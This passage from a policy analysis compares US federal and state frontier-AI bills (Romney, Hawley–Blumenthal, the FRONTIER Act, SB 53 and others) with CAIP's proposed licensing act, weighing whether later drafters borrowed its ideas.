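The Romney bill and CAIP's act both use the word "rubrics", an ordinary term for scoring guides. The bill's office would judge test results against "standardized rubrics", and CAIP's agency would score applications against rubrics. The resemblance is limited, because the bill's rubrics would measure a model's safeguards, while CAIP's would also measure the applicant's reputation and resources.

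There is better evidence that the bill grew out of its sponsors' own earlier work. Its findings cite a September 2023 hearing on AI and national security, held seven months before CAIP's launch by a subcommittee on which Romney was the senior Republican. A week after the launch, he and three of the bill's other sponsors published a framework for oversight of extreme AI risks that covered hardware, development and deployment. CAIP's text could have influenced the details during the eight months between the framework and the bill, but the framework already contained the main design.

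Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, too late for a committee to consider it. It lapsed on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended and he retired.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied.

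Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as "pre-market approvals", which is too strong. A developer must take part in the programme, but the text does not require a good result. A company that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a report that the model was likely to escape human control.

The bill would leave the decision about permits for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing before deciding on permits addresses the commenter's objection that CAIP's act tried dozens of untested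 measures at once, but it also means that nobody could stop a dangerous model while the department was learning.

Some of the definitions are far too broad to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asks for 500 would qualify. CAIP's definition of a major security risk at least required a large-scale danger.

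The fine is also less severe than it looks. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every half hour, though Biometric Update judged that a fine of $1 million a day would "bite" even the largest companies. That figure is a minimum, so a court could impose more.

The senators also took the opposite view from CAIP on who may change the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. That removes Chilson's worry about an agency extending its own reach, but a change in either direction could take years.

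There is good evidence that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill copied language from Romney's bill rather than from the act. Romney's bill defines "deploy" as an action by a developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model outside the developer's custody, including by releasing an open-source model. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition repeats this almost word for word. Both bills also count a company as a developer if it has taken "steps to initiate a training run". The later drafters almost certainly worked from Romney's bill or a common source.

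The policy itself has earlier precedents. Hawley and Blumenthal called for licensing in their own framework of September 2023. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which never became law, proposed AI risk evaluation in the Energy Department three months after CAIP's launch. CAIP is an unlikely source for the choice of that department, because it wanted a new agency.

In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

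### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt so far came from the House, where Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a wide-ranging AI law in June 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they then split it so that each part could go to the right committee. The part on catastrophic risks became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors.

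The bill licenses auditors instead of models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three levels of duty for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations:

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety plan and follow it; register; have a yearly audit |
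| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verification organisation would apply for a licence by submitting a plan that describes its tests and staff. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored.

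That gives auditors a reason to be strict, which CAIP's first draft did not give its private evaluators. The conflict of interest remains because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but an auditor that judges its clients too favourably risks losing its whole business.

The bill's largest gap is that a developer can release a model even after the organisation concludes and reports that it is not safe enough. The government can step in only when a catastrophe is present or impending. Under RAIA, the developer would have lost its permit after such an assessment. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that says it developed this approach to independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early.

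The standard is also more lenient than CAIP's, because it accepts a model's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. For the most dangerous systems, CAIP's agency would have asked for something close to proof that the disaster could not happen. Most people would want better odds than 1%, but they would also be reluctant to give up all of a technology's benefits until someone proved it safe.

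The FRONTIER Act would prevent the Under Secretary from tightening its compute and spending thresholds, whereas CAIP's bill made it hard for the agency to loosen its rules. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years and could only raise them. If algorithms keep improving at the rate assumed above, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 two years earlier, and the Under Secretary would have no power to bring it under the law.

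### Better emergency powers

The emergency section improves on the act's in almost every respect. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each could pay up to $648 million for idle hardware over the first 135 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

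The section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. CAIP's act seems to have had no such limit.

The export controls on Anthropic's models are a more likely source for the section on emergency orders than CAIP's draft. The 4 June version gave no agency the power to block a release. The Commerce Department imposed the controls eight days later, and the 23 July bill included a full set of rules for emergency orders. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but by then Congress had a recent example of what could happen without such rules.

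### What happens to the FRONTIER Act next

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Keith expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the committee in January (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

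Trahan was already rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would require more incident reporting, add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates her outline to 19 November and notes that she had not released the full text.

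Congress has made slightly more progress on the technical office that would support such a law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the Commerce Department's AI standards centre into law. Saxena found in September that none of the package had reached the House floor.

### The state laws

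The FRONTIER Act draws mainly on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill. The wording of the two texts is too close to have been written independently. Both use the terms "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident", and both define catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

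SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and a report by experts he asked for advice after the veto. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months before CAIP's launch, so the act can't have been the starting point for SB 1047. SB 53 requires safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but not permits.

Before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as "closely related" laws on frontier safety, and listed all three as state laws that a clause in the original FRONTIER Act would override. The similarities among the three laws can be explained without any influence from CAIP.

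Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a related Utah bill, HB 286, which would have required large developers above 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Since a Republican administration fought a Republican's bill about published plans, it would not have accepted CAIP's permits at the time.

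### The federal review system of 2026

The administration nevertheless turned the voluntary reviews in its June 2026 executive order into something like a licence. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The system was already in use by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch.

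That took about twelve days, far less than the 60 CAIP's act would allow for one permit, but OpenAI did not have the published criteria, deadlines or appeals that the act would provide.

The Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026. Officials disclaimed any power to require permits, which they were unlikely to have done if they had been following CAIP's act.

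### Model bills and bans

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 model state bill is the closest match to the act's liability section. Both reject the defence that nobody could have expected a model's behaviour. There is no documented link between the two texts, though people in this small field often see each other's drafts. The two organisations share a concern about extinction and read the same legal scholars, so they could easily have reached the same rule independently.

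In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to ban superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the same threshold at which the act's first duties begin. The shared number is weak evidence that the treaty borrowed from the act, because the institute had wanted a worldwide halt long before CAIP published anything, and two groups could easily choose the same round power of ten. The rules also differ greatly, since the act would only require developers who crossed the threshold to register and run tests, while crossing it under the treaty would break international law.

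### Which ideas came back

The ideas that recur in later bills all have sources older than the act.

| Idea in the act | Where it came back | An older source |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in training compute | All three congressional bills | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 |
| Federal check before release | Romney bill; in part, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, September 2023 |
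| Identity checks on computing customers | Romney bill | The Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud companies, January 2024 |
| Emergency halt | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | The Gladstone plan, March 2024 |
| Strict liability | The Future of Life Institute's model bill | The common law on abnormally dangerous activities |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53; the House draft of June 2026 | Earlier federal whistleblower laws |

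Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) mentions whistleblower protections in the House draft, but the nine sections of the FRONTIER Act do not keep them.

CAIP seems to have followed others in setting its compute threshold. Biden's order applied to models "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, and the same words appear in SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. CAIP adopted the figure only in its rewrite, after most other drafters had settled on it.

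The three congressional bills leave out the act's most distinctive features, including the 80% benchmark rule, the random panels of AI Judges, the permit to possess model weights and the 20% provision on vetoed rules. None uses the term "major security risk" or, more importantly, requires permission to start training. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a training run, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

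One would expect this pattern if the later drafters had never read CAIP's bill, and roughly the same pattern if they had read it and kept only the ideas that other people already supported. The bill's most unusual clauses would be the best evidence of copying, but a cautious congressional lawyer would delete those first.

A former CAIP employee says that congressional offices accepted edits from the group. Those edits are a more promising place to look for its influence than the published bills. An accepted edit could be an important clause or a corrected definition, and the bill wouldn't show who suggested it. Congress exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't demand the drafts. They will become public only if the offices or CAIP's former staff release them.
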